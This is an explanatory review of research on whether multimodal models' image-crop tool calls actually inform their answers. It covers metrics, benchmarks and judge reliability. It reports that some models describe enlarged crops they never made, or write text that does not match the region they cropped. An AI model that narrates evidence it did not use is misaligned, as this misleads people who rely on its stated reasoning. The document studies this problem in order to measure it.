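# Faithfulness of image-cropping tool calls in multimodal reasoning models

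## How models reason with image crops, and what makes a crop faithful

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Since 2025, several of these models have been able to work on an image while they reason about it, which developers call "thinking with images". They usually do this with a crop-and-zoom tool, a function that the model calls with the coordinates of a rectangle in the image. The tool returns an enlarged copy of that area, and the model continues reasoning with the copy added to its input.

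A model's crop may not have led to the answer that follows it, although a reader who sees which part of a photograph the model enlarged will naturally assume that it did. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeV* that correct answers often come with crops of the wrong region. Roughly speaking, a crop is faithful if it contributed to the answer in the way it appears to have.

### One attempt, step by step

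A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, consisting of the reasoning text, tool calls, returned crops and final answer. For example, a model might be given an 8K photograph of a park (7680 by 4320 pixels) and asked, "What colour is the collar of the dog by the fountain?" Its input begins with a description of the tool, followed by the photograph and the question. The model might first write that the dog is small and stands just right of centre, and then write a tool call.

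*Learning Where to Look* (2026) documents the call format of Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba. The call is short structured text that specifies the function, the image and a box, with coordinates from 0 to 1000 along each side of the image. A box from (600, 500) to (683, 583) covers about 640 by 360 pixels of the park photograph. A program outside the model cuts out that rectangle and adds it to the model's context as a new image, the returned crop. The model then reasons further and either calls again or answers. In each call, image 0 is the original and higher numbers refer to earlier crops, so the model can crop those too.

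*Walk the Talk* (2026) uses a nearly identical tool and notes that earlier systems let the model label the box but usually treated the label as optional. Such a format doesn't force the reasoning text and the box to agree, so a model can write that it will enlarge the dog and then give the coordinates of the fountain.

Hou and colleagues write a rollout as τ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T), where x is the image and question. Each action a is a stretch of reasoning, a tool call or the final answer, and each o is the tool's output, which is empty if the action was not a call. Every action depends on everything before it. The rollout ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on turns or length.

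The original photograph stays in the context throughout, so the model can draw on it as well as the crop, the question and its own text when it answers.

### Why an enlarged crop should help

An encoder first turns an image into a limited number of visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside words. A large image often has to be shrunk to fit. Wu and Xie (2023) pointed out in *V\** that encoders of the time had often been trained on images of 224 by 224 or 336 by 336 pixels and could miss details in larger ones. In their survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, Su, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe encoding the image only once as an information bottleneck.

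Shrinking an image to fit a model's input limits can remove small details. According to Anthropic's guide *Giving Claude a Zoom Tool for Reading Fine Image Detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025), one visual token in its Claude models covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels, and the high-resolution models accept at most 4,784 tokens per image and 2,576 pixels along a side. The park photograph would shrink to 2,576 by 1,449 pixels, and a collar 60 pixels wide in the original would become 20 pixels wide, less than one patch. If the tool instead crops a region of 640 by 360 pixels from the original and enlarges it to the same limit, the collar becomes about 240 pixels wide and spans eight or nine patches. This helps only if the tool crops the full-resolution original, because the shrunken copy has lost the detail.

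Cropping can greatly improve accuracy. In the guide's demonstration, Claude had to judge which of two chart lines was higher at a point where they were about 8 pixels apart. It was wrong in 36 of 40 attempts without the crop tool and right in all 40 with it. In July 2026 tests on a benchmark of 100 dense charts, the tool raised Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 29% to 73%. In these cases, the first encoding of the image had lost the detail needed to answer. When the encoding keeps that detail, a crop adds little, and the model can answer correctly whatever it crops.

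### From o3 to the open models

Early systems followed a fixed script to search images. In Wu and Xie's system, a language model listed the objects it could not make out, a separate search model located them, and a program passed the crops back to the language model. *InSight-doc* (2026) reports that these early methods typically allowed only one, rigid round of search.

In *Thinking with images* (April 2025), OpenAI announced that its o3 model could crop, zoom and rotate images within its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, without help from separate specialised models. The company also reported that o3 could make redundant tool calls, and that it could misperceive an image and answer wrongly even when its tool calls were good. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT.

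*DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI did not disclose how o3 does this. Other groups set out to reproduce the behaviour in open-weight models. Five of these efforts matter most for research on faithfulness.

- **DeepEyes** (May 2025) starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an earlier Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters. It learned to crop through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples.
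- **Pixel-Reasoner** appeared the same month and has the same base. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, first trained it on 7,500 synthetic reasoning traces, because the base model was poor at using the new operations, and then applied reinforcement learning.
- **Mini-o3** also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its makers designed it for long searches. Lai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-o3*, allowed six turns per rollout in training, yet accuracy kept rising in testing as they raised the limit to 32.
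- **Thyme** has no fixed crop function. It writes Python code, which a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) executes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Thyme*, let that code crop, rotate, adjust contrast or calculate, and the model decides whether to write any.
- **Qwen3-VL** is a general-purpose family. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists versions from 2 to 235 billion parameters, of which the studies of cropping mostly use the 4B and 8B.

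Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) audited all five in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, with Qwen3-VL in both sizes. Most of what researchers know about faithful cropping comes from open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and may not apply to the much larger commercial ones.

### What the benchmarks ask

Three benchmarks recur, and all of them use questions about small things in large images. V* Bench, from Wu and Xie, has 191 images averaging 2246 by 1582 pixels. The questions for 115 of them concern an attribute of one object, such as its colour or material, and the questions for the other 76 concern the relative position of two objects. All are multiple choice, with two or four options. People score 99% and random guessing scores 36%, so a model can often be right without finding the object. GPT-4V scored 55% in late 2023 and o3 scored 95.7% in April 2025, which leaves little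 room for further improvement on V*.

*Divide, Conquer and Combine* (2024) introduced HR-Bench, which has two versions. HR-Bench 8K uses images of about 8K resolution. For HR-Bench 4K, the makers marked the relevant objects by hand and cropped a 4K piece around them from each 8K image, so part of the searching is already done. *Revisiting Multimodal KV Cache Compression* (2025) describes two sets of 100 samples. One covers single objects, including their attributes and any text on them. The other requires combining several elements, as in reading a map or chart or comparing positions.

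VisualProbe is harder. Lai and colleagues built it from high-resolution images with small targets and many distracting objects, to force trial and error. They report 500 test questions across easy, medium and hard levels, though *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* (2026) gives level sizes of 141, 268 and 106, which total 515. *Deep But Reliable* (2025) reports that even people have difficulty finding the target on the hard level. Mini-o3 scores 88.2% on V* and 48.0% on VisualProbe's hard level. The questions are open-ended, so models can't guess from listed options, and a correct answer is somewhat better evidence that the model found the target.

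### Training on the final answer

In reinforcement learning the model attempts many questions, and an algorithm makes the attempts that earned a reward more probable. An outcome-only reward depends on the final answer and ignores how the tool was used; in its simplest form it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model produces a group of rollouts, 16 in the training of both DeepEyes and Mini-o3, and the algorithm gives rollout *i* an advantage

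A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update applies that same advantage to everything the model wrote in the rollout, including the reasoning text, box coordinates and answer. A positive advantage raises the probability of that output and a negative one lowers it, within a cap on the size of the change.

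If two rollouts both answer "blue", one after cropping the collar and the other after cropping the fountain, they earn the same credit. Training can still reinforce good crops indirectly, because if they make correct answers more common, rollouts that contain them will score above their group's average more often. But this effect is weak on any question the model can answer from the full image.

In the DeepEyes experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that the model soon stopped cropping without an extra incentive. That version still scored 87.4% on V*, compared with 90.1% for the final model, but only 55.4% on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 72.6%. To fix this, they added a bonus for rollouts that answer correctly and include at least one crop. Su, Wang and colleagues met the same problem in Pixel-Reasoner. They attributed it to the model's initial lack of skill with the tool and to the many training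 questions that don't require it. They give a bonus for using a visual operation when the share of a question's rollouts that use one falls below a threshold. Both bonuses reward making a call, whatever the crop shows. Later reward designs grade the crops themselves.

### What it means for a crop to be faithful

The term "faithful" comes from research on written explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that explanations can be plausible but unfaithful. In one experiment, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right option was always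 "(A)". Models shifted towards (A) on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The results varied widely between tasks.

A returned crop is always a real piece of the image, so it can't be false the way a sentence written by the model can. Its apparent role in the answer can still mislead, and we can ask four separate questions about that role. Does the crop show the right object? Does a judge find that it supports the model's answer (relevance)? Could a judge who sees only the crops answer the question correctly (sufficiency)? Would the answer have been different if the returned crop had shown something else (causal use)?

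The example of the dog in the park shows how these differ. The dog's collar is blue. The third column of the table shows the answer the model would have given if the tool had returned a patch of grass.

| The crop shows | Answer | Answer with grass | Right object | Relevance | Sufficiency | Causal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog, collar hidden by fur | blue | blue | yes | no | no | no |
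| A different dog in a red collar | red | red | no | yes | no | no |
| The dog, blue collar in clear view | red | red | yes | no | yes | no |
| The dog, blue collar in clear view | blue | blue | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A blue frisbee | blue | red | no | no | no | yes |
| The dog, blue collar in clear view | blue | red | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The crop in the fourth row would pass inspection, but the model had already picked up the colour from the full photograph, and the crop made no difference. Someone who examines only the rollout cannot tell this case from the one in the last row. Causal use of a crop also does not guarantee good reasoning. In the frisbee example, the crop changed the answer, but the answer was right by luck.

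Causal use is closest to what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by faithfulness, since it concerns the process that produced the answer. The other three properties concern the crop's content. Researchers do not always use the term this way. For example, the "faithful tool-use rate" of Hou and colleagues counts how often a correct answer comes with at least one crop that shows something the question mentions. This tests whether a crop shows the right object, and the fourth row would pass.

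### Three routes to an answer

Wang and colleagues make causal use precise by drawing the ways in which the image and question can lead to an answer:

```
image + question ------------------------------> answer
image + question --> call --> returned crop ---> answer
image + question --> call ---------------------> answer
```

On the direct route, the model answers from the full photograph, as it would with no tool. On the route through the crop, the call selects a region, and what that region shows affects the answer. A reader of the rollout assumes the model took this route. There is also a shortcut, in which the call itself can shift the answer whatever the tool returns, because the call is text in the model's context. Wang and colleagues give the example of a zoom call that raises the model's confidence in a guess it had already made. In the park example, a model that leans towards "red"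 and calls for a closer look might become surer of "red" even if the tool returned a crop of grass.

All three routes can operate in the same rollout, and its text does not show how much each contributed. Comparing finished rollouts does not show this either, because hard questions may make a model both crop more and make more mistakes. Crops could then correlate with wrong answers even if they did no harm.

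An intervention avoids this problem. The experimenter sets one part of the process by hand, cutting it off from its usual causes, and lets the rest run. Wang and colleagues use Judea Pearl's notation, in which do(X = x) means that the experimenter has set X to x. To intervene on a crop, the experimenter leaves the model's call unchanged but returns a different piece of the image. The effect is the difference in outcome, usually accuracy, between the altered and normal conditions. Measuring it requires averaging over many rollouts, because models choose their words partly at random and a single answer may change by chance. Lai and colleagues run each V* and VisualProbe question 32 times for this reason.

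Different interventions measure different effects of a crop call. Removing the tool removes both the crop's content and the call itself, so any loss of accuracy combines the effects of the two. Replacing the crop while keeping the call changes only the content. But if the experimenter replaces every crop in a rollout, the model may respond to the strange images with calls it would not otherwise have made, and the measured effect includes those reactions. Replacing one crop and holding everything before it fixed avoids this, but measures only the effect of that one step.

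## Inspecting crops for the object in question

The most direct way to study a model's crops is to look at them, which requires only a record of finished rollouts. Hou and colleagues, who presented CodeV at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, used a judge model for this. A judge model is a separate vision-language model that grades crops or answers, and theirs was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their procedure has four steps:

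1. Run the model on every question in a benchmark, and record its returned crops and whether its final answer was correct.
2. Send each crop to GPT-4o on its own, together with the question. GPT-4o returns 1 if anything the question mentions is clearly visible in the crop, and 0 otherwise.
3. Mark the rollout as faithful if at least one of its crops received a 1.
4. Divide the number of rollouts that are both correct and faithful by the number that are correct.

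GPT-4o receives neither the reasoning text nor the final answer. Hou and colleagues graded only what the tool returned because they considered it easier to verify than a model's reasoning.

On V*, the faithful tool-use rate, which is the share of correct answers that were faithful, was 57% for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. For the other correct answers, the model made no crop, or none that showed anything the question mentioned. Each model had roughly 150 to 160 correct answers, so sampling error alone could shift each rate by about 8 points in either direction. The 14-point gap between the models is probably real, but a 5-point gap would be weak evidence of a difference.

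### A share of what?

These percentages are shares of rollouts, although Hou and colleagues describe them as shares of "tool calls". That description makes it easy to mistake DeepEyes's 57% for the share of its crops that were relevant. A rollout with six crops, one of them relevant, counts as one faithful rollout, and a correct rollout with no crops counts as unfaithful.

For DeepEyes, the share of relevant crops was probably higher than 57%. In the causal audit by Wang and colleagues, 19.4% of DeepEyes's V* rollouts contained no call, and nearly all the others contained exactly one. If the same was true of the correct answers in Hou and colleagues' test, about 71% of the crops made for those answers were relevant (57 / 80.6). For a model that makes many crops per question, the share of relevant crops could easily be lower than the reported figure.

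In the paper's supplement, Hou and colleagues report rollouts that are both faithful and correct as a share of all questions, and also call this measure "faithful". Dividing it by accuracy gives the share of correct answers that are faithful. For Pixel-Reasoner on V*, this is 34.1 / 79.6 = 43%, which matches the earlier figure. The last column below gives this share for every result.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy (%) | Faithful and correct, % of all questions | Faithful, % of correct answers |
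|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 59 |
| V* | Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 43 |
| V* | Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 8 |
| HR-Bench 4K | DeepEyes | 73.1 | 24.7 | 34 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Pixel-Reasoner | 70.1 | 20.1 | 29 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Thyme | 76.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | DeepEyes | 69.1 | 6.7 | 10 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Pixel-Reasoner | 68.5 | 7.6 | 11 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Thyme | 71.2 | 1.2 | 2 |

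The conversion gives 59% for DeepEyes on V* rather than 57%. The difference is about three questions, and Hou and colleagues don't explain it.

Correct answers whose crops contain the object are better reported as a share of all correct answers than as a share of all questions. The share of all questions can never exceed accuracy, so it falls when a model gets more questions wrong, even if its crops match its answers as well as before.

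*FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) correctly cites the CodeV result as a share of samples, but its own measure uses a third denominator, correct rollouts that contain at least one crop. A different judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, decides whether any crop helps to answer the question. The *FaithEyes* 7B model scores 86.7% on V*, 76.2% on HR-Bench 4K and 53.1% on HR-Bench 8K. These figures are not comparable with DeepEyes's 57% because they exclude rollouts without crops.

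FaithEyes can also discard crops it classifies as unhelpful. With this filter on, the 8B version's rate on HR-Bench 8K rises from 70.8% to 91.2%. Part of that rise may be automatic, since a rollout whose only crop is discarded is also excluded from the denominator.

### Thyme and the crops it never made

Thyme's rates are very low mainly because it rarely crops. Hou and colleagues inspected its rollouts by hand and found that fewer than 10% included a visual tool call. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues designed Thyme to decide whether to write code based on a problem's type and difficulty.

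The few crops Thyme made may have been mostly good. If it cropped in fewer than 10% of V* rollouts, and 7.0% of all V* questions had both a correct answer and a relevant crop, then at least 70% of the rollouts with a crop had both. The equivalent figure for DeepEyes is about 62%, using the call rate from the causal audit.

Hou and colleagues found a more troubling problem in some of Thyme's other rollouts. The model often reasoned in text alone while assuming a "cropped image" that it had never produced. In the park example from the previous section, such a model might write that the enlarged view shows a blue collar when there was no enlarged view. This would mislead someone who reads only the text, but checking the tool log would expose the problem immediately.

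Hou and colleagues don't say how many rollouts contain an imaginary crop. They chart rollouts without tool use separately from those with irrelevant crops, but the first group also includes cases in which the model answered from the full photograph. Those answers don't mislead anyone about the role of a crop, yet they lower the faithful tool-use rate as much as imaginary crops do.

Other tests give different rates for how often Thyme calls its tool. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, recorded calls on 16% of perception questions and 7% of reasoning questions in their own benchmark. But Wang, Xing and colleagues report an average of 1.0 calls per question on V* and HR-Bench 4K, and 1.1 on HR-Bench 8K. Differences in prompts or the code environment could be responsible, and a count of tool calls may include code that produces no crop. Until someone explains the discrepancy,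 Thyme's faithful tool-use rates are best treated as results from one test set-up.

### What the measure lets through and what it rejects

Hou and colleagues describe the judge's task as deciding whether a crop contains the object or region the question refers to. The actual prompt is looser, and a crop passes if it contains any object mentioned in the question. For "What colour is the collar of the dog by the fountain?", a crop of the fountain alone should receive a 1. A crop of a different dog should pass too, because the judge can't tell where in the photograph it came from. On V*'s relative-position questions, a crop of either object passes, even if it can't be used to answer the question.

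The measure also favours models that crop more often. Suppose each crop had a 30% chance of showing something the question mentions, independently of the others. A rollout with one crop would pass 30% of the time, one with three crops 66%, and one with six 88%. Real crops aren't independent, but a model that makes more crops still gets more chances to pass.

Very large crops may also pass. In one rollout that Hou and colleagues publish as an unfaithful example, the question is where a person stands in relation to a recycle bin, and the photograph is 7680 by 4992 pixels. The model's second crop runs from (0, 0) to (7000, 4000), about 73% of the photograph, so enlarging it reveals little new detail. However, Hou and colleagues' judge prompt sets no limit on crop size, and a clearly visible person would be enough for a score of 1. The model described its first crop as showing the person without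 the bin. If that description is accurate, the first crop should also have passed.

The measure is too strict for searches that end by elimination. Suppose the park contains two fountains, and the model enlarges the area around one, finds no dog there, and correctly concludes that the question is about the dog it can already see beside the other. If the crop shows only grass and a path, it receives a 0, although it contributed to the answer. This should matter little for DeepEyes, which almost always stops after one crop, and more for models such as Mini-o3 that search over many turns.

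For DeepEyes, then, the leniency about objects probably outweighs the strictness, so the share of correct answers with a crop of the right object may be lower than 57%. The figure also depends on how well GPT-4o's verdicts match people's. Because the figure doesn't measure whether the crops affect the model's answers, Hou and colleagues separately tested the effect of corrupting them.

### A check against hand-drawn boxes

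Li and colleagues avoided the need for a judge by having annotators draw a box around the smallest area needed to answer each question. Their benchmark, ViEBench, has 200 high-resolution images, half with perception questions and half with questions that also require reasoning or background knowledge. On average, the box covers 0.32% of the image for perception questions and 0.63% for reasoning questions.

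A crop counts as grounded if it contains more than half of the annotators' box, or if more than half of the crop lies inside that box. Like the CodeV measure, this rule accepts a crop of the entire image.

The paper's grounding percentages appear to leave out questions on which the model made no call, though the paper doesn't say so. Thyme called its tool on 16% of the 100 perception questions, yet the paper reports a grounded crop on 38%. The published figures of 38%, 0%, 44% and 19% for its four outcomes match 6, 0, 7 and 3 out of 16. Thyme's results are therefore based on 16 perception questions and, by the same logic, 7 reasoning questions. The table shows the perception results, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

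| Model | Questions with a call (%) | Correct, grounded (% of those with a call) | Correct, not grounded (% of those with a call) | Grounded, % of correct answers with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 100 | 41 | 38 | 52 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 95 | 54 | 24 | 69 |
| Thyme | 16 | 38 | 44 | 46 |
| Mini-o3 | 97 | 65 | 8 | 89 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98 | 66 | 9 | 88 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93 | 71 | 9 | 89 |
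| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 | 62 | 11 | 85 |

By either method, only about half of DeepEyes's correct answers involve a relevant crop, so its low rate on V* is unlikely to be an artefact of GPT-4o's judgements. However, the two older models swap places, with Pixel-Reasoner well behind DeepEyes on V* but well ahead of it here. This may be because the CodeV measure counts rollouts without a call against a model, while this one does not.

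Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models do much better, though the 235B Qwen3-VL model is no better than the 8B. On reasoning questions, the rates are 6 to 12 points lower for every model except Thyme. Crop size may explain some of the newer models' advantage, since Li and colleagues found that Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL tend to draw large boxes that contain the whole target, while DeepEyes draws tighter ones.

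In Li and colleagues' data on perception questions, about 14% of DeepEyes's wrong answers came with a grounded crop, compared with 52% of its correct ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures are about 29% and 88%. We would expect this gap if good crops help, but also if objects that are easy to find are easy to recognise without a crop.

In one published rollout, Thyme was asked about the colour of a hat worn by a child in a yellow shirt. It wrote that it would zoom in on the right area, but its coordinates selected irrelevant background. It still gave the correct colour.

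### Newer models and their wrong answers

Studies of newer models from November 2026 have counted how many wrong answers involved crops that missed the necessary evidence, which is not the same as measuring how often tool use is faithful. *Learning Where to Look* traces about 74% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on V* to such crops. After reinforcement learning in the style of DeepEyes, that share rose to 79%, but accuracy also rose, from 88.0% to 90.1%. On 191 questions, these figures correspond to 17 misses among 23 wrong answers before training and 15 among 19 after it, so the number of misses fell slightly.

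*ViRA* (2026) reports a very different pattern for two 9B models on its own benchmark of 2,286 images. When the models first viewed each photograph at 1 megapixel, no crop covered the object in 21% of ViRA-9B's wrong answers and 23% of those from Qwen3.5-9B with a zoom tool. ViRA-9B gave 78% of its wrong answers after a crop had covered the object.

The two papers define a miss differently, which may explain part of the gap. In *ViRA*, a crop counts as covering the object if it contains at least half of the object's box, even if the crop is too large to be useful. *Learning Where to Look* requires the crop to contain enough evidence to answer. Neither result measures how often these models answer correctly after a miss, so neither can be compared directly with DeepEyes's 57%.

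### Why the rates fall on larger images

DeepEyes's faithfulness rate among correct answers drops from 59% on V* to 34% on HR-Bench 4K and 10% on HR-Bench 8K. Its accuracy falls much less, from 84.8% to 69.1%. Hou and colleagues attribute the decline in faithfulness to small regions being harder to locate in larger, more complex scenes.

The step from 4K to 8K supports this explanation best. The 4K images are cut from the 8K ones, so the larger version mainly adds surroundings, with four times the area to search. The step from V* to HR-Bench 4K is harder to interpret because the questions change too. HR-Bench includes maps and charts, where a useful crop may not show any object named in the question.

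A model often has to choose its first box from a shrunken copy of the image. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) tested how this affects Qwen3-VL-8B, using questions that the model got wrong from the full image but right when given a zoom on the correct region. On V*, the model's own box covered the centre of the target for 33% of these questions when the first view was shrunk by a factor of 17, and for 46% when it was shrunk by a factor of 4. These percentages rest on only 63 and 48 questions, respectively. On another benchmark, ZoomBench, less shrinking did not help, and the corresponding figures were 57% and 56%.

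The *ViRA* results agree with those on V*. When ViRA-9B received the photographs at maximum resolution instead of 1 megapixel, wrong answers with no crop on the object fell from about 6% of all images to about 2%. For Qwen3.5-9B, they fell from about 10% to 7%. At 1 megapixel, ViRA-9B zoomed exactly once in 94% of rollouts, so it rarely corrected a bad first box.

Choosing coordinates also seems to be the least certain part of a rollout. *Learning Where to Look* measured the entropy of Qwen3-VL-8B's output on V*. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens, and it averaged 0.52 for box coordinates, 0.23 for reasoning text and 0.006 for answers.

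DeepEyes still answers 69% of HR-Bench 8K questions correctly. It probably gets most of those answers from the full image, since its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 63.6% with no tool in Hou and colleagues' tests.

Two technical problems could also lower the rates on larger images. If a crop is very large, the judge may receive a shrunken version in which the object is no longer clearly visible. And if a model chooses coordinates on a shrunken copy of the image but the program applies them to the original without rescaling, the crop will land in the wrong place. Wang, Xing and colleagues, using a different judge and different models, also found lower rates on larger images, but the decline was smaller. Their 8B model's rate fell from 91.6% on V* to 70.8% on HR-Bench 8K, so a rate as low as DeepEyes's 10% is not inevitable at that resolution.

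## Judging whether crops support and suffice for the answer

A crop can show the right object and still not answer the question. If the question is whether the dog is to the left or right of the fountain, a crop of only the dog isn't enough to answer it. Hou and colleagues' judge would pass that crop because it accepts any one of the objects mentioned. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses two stricter tests. One checks whether the crops support the answer the model gave, and the other checks whether they are enough to answer the question without the rest of the image.

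Before designing the tests, they read V* rollouts from DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner and found three kinds of mistake. Some crops had nothing to do with the question, some showed only part of what was needed to answer it, and sometimes the model misread a good crop.

### Relevance and sufficiency

For relevance, GPT-4o receives the question, the model's answer, and all the crops in the rollout with their box coordinates. Liu and colleagues instruct it to split the answer into separate claims and check each one against the crops. A claim passes if it is visible in a crop or follows from something visible, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail the whole answer. Their prompt gives the example of a crop of clothes on a floor, with the answer that a person changed clothes for work. The right verdict is "No", since neither a person nor any sign of work is visible. In symbols,

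Rel(V, A) = 1 if J_R(V, A) = "Yes", and 0 otherwise,

where V is the set of crops, A is the model's answer and J_R is GPT-4o's verdict. The first version of the paper called this property "reliability".

For sufficiency, GPT-4o receives the question, crops and coordinates, but neither the original image nor the model's answer. It has to answer the question itself, or write "I don't know" if the crops don't show enough. Then

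Suf(V) = 1 if J_S(V) = A_GT, and 0 otherwise,

where J_S is GPT-4o's own answer and A_GT is the correct one. In both tests, GPT-4o judges each rollout several times, because its output varies, and Liu and colleagues combine the results. A model's score is the percentage of rollouts that pass.

Both scores leave out rollouts with no crop but include wrong answers, whereas the faithful tool-use rate covers only correct answers. The V* percentages fit totals of 170 rollouts for DeepEyes and 183 for Pixel-Reasoner, out of 191 questions. Pixel-Reasoner's total agrees with its reported average of 0.96 tool calls per question. DeepEyes's average is exactly 1, however, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why 21 of its rollouts are missing. Its score of 50.0% would be 44.5% if all 21 had failed the relevance test and 55.5% if all had passed.

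| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy with crops (%) | Relevance (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | DeepEyes | 89.0 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| V* | Pixel-Reasoner | 87.4 | 26.2 | 41.0 |
| HR-Bench 4K | DeepEyes | 76.3 | 38.1 | 44.1 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Pixel-Reasoner | 76.1 | 32.4 | 41.6 |
| HR-Bench 8K | DeepEyes | 70.8 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Pixel-Reasoner | 73.7 | 21.9 | 34.0 |

On V*, Pixel-Reasoner answered 160 of the 183 questions correctly, but its crops supported only 48 of its answers. It therefore answered at least 112 questions (61% of the 183) correctly without support from the crops.

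The model may have reached these answers without guessing, because it still has the full photograph. It could reasonably take a detail from the crop and the surroundings from the original, and it would fail both tests if the answer depended on the surroundings. Liu and colleagues count this against the model because they define a faithful crop as one that contains enough information to reach the correct answer on its own. This standard is demanding, and a crop can causally affect the answer without meeting it.

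### One object or two

The averages hide a large difference between questions about one object and questions that relate two or more.

| Questions | DeepEyes relevance (%) | DeepEyes sufficiency (%) | Pixel-Reasoner relevance (%) | Pixel-Reasoner sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*, one object | 75.7 | 85.4 | 35.1 | 45.0 |
| V*, two objects | 10.5 | 19.4 | 12.5 | 34.7 |
| HR-Bench 4K, one object | 53.0 | 62.5 | 38.9 | 48.4 |
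| HR-Bench 4K, several elements | 23.3 | 25.8 | 24.7 | 33.3 |
| HR-Bench 8K, one object | 31.6 | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.6 |
| HR-Bench 8K, several elements | 17.3 | 16.3 | 15.2 | 26.3 |

DeepEyes's crops supported its answer in 78 of 103 rollouts on one-object questions and in 7 of 67 on two-object questions. Yet its accuracy on the two types was similar, at 90% and 87%.

The small size of DeepEyes's crops explains much of this. They cover 0.74% of a V* image on average, or roughly 160 by 160 pixels at the average image size that Wu and Xie report. That is enough for one small object, but the other object may be hundreds of pixels away. A single crop that includes both has to span the distance between them, so it can't be enlarged as much. Two separate crops would also work, since their coordinates show which object is further left or higher up, but DeepEyes almost always stops after one.

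Pixel-Reasoner's crops are about 13 times larger, covering 9.9% of the image. Liu and colleagues note that they often contain much unrelated content, which fits the model's weak results on single objects. But a larger crop is more likely to include the second object, and on two-object questions Pixel-Reasoner's crops are sufficient more often than DeepEyes's (25 of 72 rollouts against 13 of 67). DeepEyes's overall lead on V* therefore comes entirely from questions about one object.

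The relevance test is probably too strict when the evidence is spread over several crops. Liu and colleagues also tested Wu and Xie's earlier system, which locates each object with a separate search model. On V*'s 76 two-object questions, its crops passed the sufficiency test 33 times but the relevance test only 3 times, so at least 30 sets of crops were sufficient but not relevant. The system gave only 19 wrong answers, so at least 11 of those 30 sets came with a correct answer. In these cases, GPT-4o answered correctly from the crops but judged that they did not support the same answer from the system.

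Some of those 11 may have been lucky guesses by GPT-4o, since V*'s two-object questions offer only two options. The coordinates may also have revealed the objects' relative position even if no crop showed both. Coordinates can't explain DeepEyes's low scores, because a single crop has no second set to compare. DeepEyes's sufficiency on these questions is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so GPT-4o probably often declined to answer.

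Later judge prompts treat incomplete evidence differently. *Learning Where to Look* gives the judge the correct answer and has it grade each crop separately as insufficient, partial or sufficient. For a question about a dog and a fountain, a crop showing only the dog could count as partial. Giving the judge the answer prevents it from guessing correctly by chance, but may also lead it to report the expected colour in a blurry crop. Because the judge never evaluates two crops together, it may grade each one as partial even when the pair shows how two objects are related.

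*SIEVES* (2026) combines support and sufficiency into one verdict. Its judge approves a rollout only if the crop contains all the visual information that the response refers to and the response matches what is visible. The judge must reject any rollout in which the model states that it relied on the full view. This rule suits a test of whether the crop alone supports the answer, but it also rejects rollouts in which the model describes its evidence honestly.

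### How far to trust the judge

Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on V* with human annotations and found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the judge and the annotators each approved half of the rollouts, they would agree on half of them by chance. A kappa of 0.80 would then mean they agree on 90%.

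Agreement was weaker on questions about relations between objects. This may be partly because of how kappa corrects for chance agreement. When nearly every verdict is "no", chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. For example, if GPT-4o and the annotators each approved 7 of DeepEyes's 67 two-object rollouts and disagreed on 4, kappa would be 0.68. If the verdicts were split evenly between "yes" and "no", the same number of disagreements would give a kappa of 0.88.

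The scores also depend on the judge model, its temperature (which controls how random its output is) and the wording of the prompt. When Liu and colleagues varied these, Pixel-Reasoner's sufficiency on V* ranged from 41% to 52%. If another group used its own judge and reported 50% for a new model, that would not be evidence of better crops.

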